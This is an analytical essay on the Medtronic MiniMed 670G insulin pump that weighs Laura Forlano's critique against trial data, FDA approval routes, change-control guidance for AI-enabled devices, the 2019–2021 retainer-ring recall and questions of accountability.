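Ammaarah Ahmed's account is the opposite of Forlano's. NICE, the body that issues health guidance in England, published it in *Life changing tech for people with type 1 diabetes*. Ahmed could not feel when her glucose was falling. In 2019 it dropped while she was driving and she had a car accident, and she later went into a coma. She got a hybrid closed loop in 2024, and on the first night she slept through for the first time in almost 12 years.

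NICE published the story to illustrate its own decision to recommend the technology, and Ahmed had been using it for only a few months. But it would be a mistake to dismiss her account for those reasons while accepting Forlano's. Ahmed's story contrasts the new system with the limitations of finger-prick testing, whereas Forlano had worn a pump and sensor for about five years before the 670G. Ahmed's experience on her first night is closer to the relief Forlano felt when her severe lows almost stopped.

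### What the next version changed

Medtronic's successor to the 670G, the 780G, can use a sensor that doesn't need routine calibration, the requirement Forlano complained about most. In *Glycemic Outcomes During Early Use of the MiniMed™ 780G* (2023), people using the 780G with this sensor left automatic control about once every ten days and did about one fingerstick a day.

Better software helped even before the sensor changed. In *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, participants used the newer algorithm with the old sensor, which still needed calibrating. They spent 94.9% of the time in automatic control and left it 1.2 times a week. By contrast, the adolescents and young adults studied by Duffus, Al Ta'ani and colleagues (2020), in *Increased proportion of time in hybrid closed-loop "Auto Mode"*, spent a median of only 38.5% of the time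 in the 670G's Auto Mode. The settings differ, since people in trials tend to use their devices more diligently. But a trial that compared the two systems directly, summarised in *New closed-loop insulin systems*, also found fewer alerts and more time in range with the newer one.

Other makers have dropped routine calibration too. Dexcom has advertised its sensor as making fingersticks "a thing of the past", though Brantly lists several exceptions. A reading can be wrong in the first 24 hours, when glucose is changing quickly, or when the wearer lies on the sensor. Pressure on the sensor during sleep can produce a false low, and the alarm then wakes someone whose glucose is fine.

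With a calibration-free system, Forlano would not have had the "Calibrate now" alerts or the exits from Auto Mode when she missed them. She would still have had alerts for low glucose, lost signals, blocked tubing and an emptying reservoir, and she would still have had to enter her meals.

Forlano's response to this kind of progress is that waiting for "the next version" is no solution. She was too pessimistic about calibration, because a later version did solve that problem. Her complaint about who bears the burden in the meantime is harder to answer, since a better sensor could not restore the sleep she had already lost. Many other users gave up Auto Mode rather than wait, and in Lal and colleagues' study, most of those who gave it up had done so within three months.

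## Who answers for harm: device approval, software changes and recalls

Forlano claims that device makers need not run clinical trials for side effects. This is true of many devices sold in the United States, but not of the 670G. The evidence a company must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) depends mainly on how dangerous the device could be and whether a similar one is already on sale.

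| Route to market | Devices it is for | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly moderate-risk devices that resemble an existing one | That the device is substantially equivalent to the existing one, usually without a clinical trial |
| De Novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, sometimes with a trial |
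| Premarket approval | The highest-risk devices | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, normally with clinical data |

Makers of many low-risk products don't have to submit an application, whereas a company with a new drug normally has to test it in people first. Forlano's contrast is therefore fair for typical devices, but these don't include a pump that changes its wearer's insulin dose. The FDA (2016) put the 670G through premarket approval, the strictest route, and approved it on September 28, 2016, a little over three months after Medtronic applied.

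### What Medtronic had to measure

The main evidence was the three-month trial without a comparison group. Innolitics' *MiniMed 670G System*, a consultancy's copy of the FDA's evidence summary, calls the trial a descriptive study with no hypothesis to test. The researchers tracked glucose, insulin doses, weight and time in Auto Mode. To assess safety, they counted serious adverse events, episodes of severe low blood sugar, ketoacidosis and unexpected effects of the device.

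Taken literally, Forlano's claim is wrong about this pump. The trial did find side effects. Participants had 24 episodes of severe high blood sugar, including five that followed a hardware or software problem involving the pump's backup battery. Medtronic fixed the software before approval.

A narrower version of the claim holds. The FDA's list of potential adverse effects ranges from seizures and death to bruising, rashes and allergy to the adhesive, but it does not include lost sleep, anxiety or low mood. Study participants filled in questionnaires about their experience at the final visit, but the planned outcomes did not include sleep or mood. In drug trials, by contrast, researchers routinely record insomnia when participants report it, and it often appears on the label.

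The trial would have been a poor test of sleep anyway. Participants had agreed in advance to calibrate the sensor and do at least four fingersticks a day. During a hotel stay, staff took blood samples every half hour through one night. At home, each participant needed a companion in the house who could hear the alarms.

Still, Medtronic could easily have learned more. The pump stores 90 days of history, and participants had to upload their data. The researchers could have counted the alarms between midnight and 6 a.m. without extra equipment, and asked the companions how often they woke up.

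Medtronic also ran a usability test in which 60 people performed typical tasks with the pump. The testers sensibly looked for mistakes that could cause a dangerous dose, but someone who can perform every task correctly in an afternoon may still find the same tasks exhausting after a year of doing them at night.

### "Alert fatigue" as an inconvenience

The FDA considered the burden of alarms at least once. In 2018 it approved wearing the 670G's sensor on the upper arm as well as the abdomen. Some alerts for high glucose were slightly less accurate on the arm, and the FDA acknowledged an increased risk of "alert fatigue" in its *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2018). It concluded that this might inconvenience users but should not harm them.

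That judgement concerned a small difference between two places to wear a sensor and did not address living with the alarms for years. But it is the clearest evidence for Forlano's narrower claim, because the FDA noticed the burden and did not count it as a harm. The FDA's reasoning is also doubtful on its own terms, because ignoring an alarm can be dangerous, and more than a third of people with automated systems in Everett and colleagues' survey often or always ignored theirs.

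According to the same document, 33% of alerts set at 70 mg/dL were false when the sensor was on the abdomen and calibrated every 12 hours. An alert counted as false if a blood test did not confirm a reading below 70 within half an hour. At 50 mg/dL, the level of the alert that users cannot turn off, 75% were false. A false alert at 50 may still wake someone whose glucose is 55 and who needs sugar. The sensor also missed 36% of real lows at the 50 mg/dL level, so Medtronic could not have made the alarm less sensitive without missing more of them.

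Approval also required Medtronic to run a one-year controlled safety study, report how many devices it sold, and tell the FDA within 30 days if it learned that a device might have contributed to a death or serious injury. It had to report malfunctions that could contribute to such harm if they happened again. Under these rules, the company would rarely have to report that a pump had woken its owner because it needed calibrating.

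### Software that changes after approval

In her 2026 article, Forlano objects that the FDA asks companies to define "what" they intend an algorithm to become as it learns. She suggests also asking "who" the algorithm's future users aim to become.

The "what" comes from the FDA's explanation of a predetermined change control plan, in which a company describes changes it expects to make to a device's software. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without applying again each time. Forlano grants that this reduces the burden on companies, but worries about what the changes will do to people's daily lives. But she leaves out the rest of the plan. On the same slide, the FDA asks "how" the algorithm will change while remaining safe and effective, and requires an assessment of the benefits and risks.

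The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans for machine learning in a 2019 discussion paper, according to the guidance text reproduced by Innolitics. A law passed in late 2022 gave the plans a statutory basis, according to a guide from the software vendor IntuitionLabs. The agency published draft guidance for AI in April 2023, followed by *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* in December 2024. The current version, issued under the same title in August 2025, applies to AI-enabled devices on all three routes to market. It consists of recommendations, so companies may propose another approach.

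The law also covers devices that do not use AI. Innolitics' *2024 Draft FDA Guidance* (2024) reproduces a separate draft guidance that applies to all types of device. The FDA planned to finalise that draft, according to its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*.

A system like Forlano's could probably qualify. The guidance defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people, and Auto Mode chooses insulin doses to reach a glucose target. But the 670G has no authorised plan, according to its entry in FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database, so Medtronic had to go back to the agency before making any change that affected safety or effectiveness. The entry lists more than 120 supplements to the original approval. FDA approved even a version of the later 780G as one of these supplements in April 2025, according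 to its *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025).

Forlano's objection therefore applies more to future devices than to the one that kept her awake. Her example also suggests that stopping these plans would not be enough. If the option she missed having when she ate pizza was the Dual Wave bolus, Auto Mode lacked it even after a full FDA review. The agency was checking whether the system was safe and effective, and a system can be both without letting people eat as they did before.

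The "who" question rests on an idea Forlano takes from the design theorist Anne-Marie Willis, that designing a device also shapes the person who uses it. It is hard to imagine a regulator assessing who a patient aims to become. Many patients would presumably say they want to be someone who thinks about diabetes less. But the FDA could ask a practical version of the question, such as whether an update will add night-time alerts or remove an option. A company could answer that in the impact assessment it already has to write.

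### A broken ring and a recall

The system works much better when a part breaks. On MiniMed 600 series pumps, including the 670G, a ring holds the insulin reservoir in place. Dropping or bumping the pump could break the ring. Medtronic warned users in its *Urgent Medical Device Recall* letter that a loose reservoir could deliver too much or too little insulin, either of which can be fatal.

Medtronic began recalling MiniMed insulin pumps in November 2019. In February 2020, two months before Forlano's essay appeared, the FDA announced the recall as Class I, the most serious kind. It covered 322,005 pumps in the United States, according to the FDA's *Medtronic Recalls MiniMed Insulin Pumps for Incorrect Insulin Dosing* (2020). Medtronic had received 26,421 complaints and knew of 2,175 injuries and one death, according to the American College of Physicians' *Insulin pumps recalled due to incorrect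 dosing* (2020). These totals alone do not prove that a faulty ring caused every injury, but there was about one complaint for every 18 pumps, based on the 481,875 distributed worldwide according to Brennan's *Medtronic Recalls Insulin Pumps After More Than 2,000 Injuries, One Death* (2020).

At first, Medtronic told users to check for the fault themselves by inspecting the ring and making sure the reservoir locked. If the reservoir did not lock, or the ring was loose, damaged or missing, they were to stop using the pump, go back to injections and ask for a replacement. Everyone else could keep using the pump but had to check it again whenever they dropped it.

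The company did not offer to replace every pump that had the original clear ring, regardless of damage or warranty status, until October 2021, according to an update that the trade magazine MPO (2020) added to its report. The replacements had a redesigned black ring. By then the recall covered 463,464 pumps in the United States, according to the FDA's later notice, *Medtronic Recalls MiniMed Insulin Pumps for Incorrect Insulin Dosing*.

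For almost two years, people whose clear rings were intact had to keep watching for a defect that Medtronic already knew about. Forlano's description of disabled people as the fixers of their machines fits this episode well. But Medtronic eventually had to answer for the ring. The FDA had a category for the fault, the company had counted the complaints, and engineers could replace the part, none of which was true of the "Calibrate now" alert.

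### How a private error becomes a public problem

Ananny's *Seeing Like an Algorithmic Error* (2022) helps explain why some failures get this treatment and others do not. He argues that an algorithmic error becomes a public problem when people see it as something that they cannot opt out of, that has shared consequences and that requires collective action. In a passage Forlano quotes, he adds that this "takes work", because someone has to show that what looks like one person's bad luck also comes from choices about data, thresholds, testing and funding.

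The retainer ring became a public problem because thousands of people complained and both Medtronic and the FDA had to keep records. Broken sleep fits Ananny's conditions less well because users could leave Auto Mode, and many did, though they could not give up insulin. But they could not redesign the sensor on their own, and surveys later showed that many had the same trouble at night. Forlano's log and performances are part of the work Ananny describes, but the surveys probably matter more to a regulator because they show that other users had the problem too.

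Patients sometimes organise in support of a device. During the 670G trial, participants petitioned the FDA without Medtronic's knowledge, and one wrote that the pump had changed their whole family's life "immensely". The diabetes news site diaTribe reported that the agency granted their request. A regulator who listened to users in 2015 and 2016 would have heard from enthusiasts as well as people tired of alarms.

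Rebecca Monteleone's idea of a "double bind" helps explain why it is hard to complain about problems in ordinary use. In *The Double Bind of Disability* (2025), which Forlano quotes, Monteleone argues that companies sell medical technology by promising independence and choice. She says disabled people then become responsible for managing their condition with it, while others question or dismiss what they know from experience.

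The 670G's labelling makes the user's responsibility explicit. Insulin pumps are not recommended for people who cannot or will not do four blood glucose tests a day, or who cannot see or hear well enough to recognise the pump's signals. In its evidence summary, the FDA also warned that people who do not use the system as intended could harm themselves. This is reasonable safety advice, but it makes exhaustion easy to mistake for non-compliance, for example when someone stops answering alerts at 3 a.m.

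The other half of the bind is less clear in this case. The FDA did consider patients' views, including evidence that some would accept a higher risk of ketoacidosis for the benefits of a pump. Feelings are also sometimes unreliable, since a person whose glucose is dangerously low may feel fine. Monteleone's argument is stronger when users' own knowledge is better than any sensor reading, as with how tired they are.

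### Who should assess and design these systems

The main drawback of Forlano's first remedy, a wider impact assessment, is that a longer trial before approval would have made people outside the trial wait longer for a pump that reduces low blood sugar. The FDA could have avoided most of that delay by requiring sleep diaries and counts of night-time alarms in the study after approval, which it already required to last a year. diaTribe reported that Medtronic was also planning a six-month study of 1,000 people to compare the 670G with an ordinary pump and sensor. That study would have been well suited to measuring the 670G's effect on sleep, since both groups would have worn sensors that could wake them.

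The findings would need to have consequences, or companies would just add a paragraph about sleep to their applications. At a minimum, the FDA could require companies to publish the typical number of night-time alerts, so patients could compare pumps before choosing one.

Her second remedy is that the people most affected should lead the development of AI. Forlano wrote one of the best-known warnings about how this can go wrong, *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), with Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss and Olaitan Awomolo. They caution against "participation-washing", in which an organisation involves people to look fair, or takes their labour and knowledge without giving them real power. They add that users already participate in machine learning by producing its data, usually unpaid and often without knowing it.

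By that standard, the 60 people in Medtronic's usability test participated, and so did Forlano every time she calibrated her sensor. None of them had a say in whether the sensor should need calibrating. Leadership would require the power to delay a product or keep an option in it, and a company has little reason to give up that power unless someone forces it to.

Even then, it matters who takes part, because volunteers for a trial or design panel are likely to be keener on the technology than most patients, and people with diabetes disagree about how many alarms they want. I would start with the people who gave up Auto Mode in the first three months, since they know most about what made it unbearable and are the least likely to volunteer.

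### Accountability when failure is normal

Forlano's 2026 article takes two positions that are in tension. She wants companies to take responsibility for harms like hers, but she also writes that "failure is the norm" with humans and machines alike, and complains that we spend a lot of time working out whom to blame "for liability reasons". Medtronic could accept the second position, because if every system fails, nobody is at fault for one more alarm at night.

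The two positions are compatible if accountability does not depend on blame. Medtronic had to report injuries that its pump "may have caused or contributed to", without waiting for proof. In 2021 it offered to replace pumps whose rings had not broken. A duty to measure lost sleep could work the same way, since a company can count night-time alarms and try to reduce them without first finding an engineer at fault.

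Blame is still useful, particularly when a company knew about a danger and did nothing, or when an injured person needs compensation. But US law limits when patients can sue for compensation. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a case about a heart catheter, the Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocks many state-law claims that a device was unsafe, although patients can still sue over violations of federal requirements. The FDA's choice of which harms to count therefore matters more for a pump like the 670G, because a patient may have little chance of getting a court to consider the others.

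Forlano also writes that the problems with these systems will never disappear, but Medtronic did redesign the ring. Her more useful suggestion is to support the people who keep things going when a system fails. When she chose the wrong health insurance and almost could not afford her insulin for the rest of the year, a Twitter acquaintance she had never met left six bottles for her at a hotel front desk. In 2024 she started T1D/sign, a group of scholars, designers and artists that has grown to more than 30 members in five countries. Such groups can help someone through a bad week and collect the complaints that regulators need, but they cannot make a company redesign its pump.
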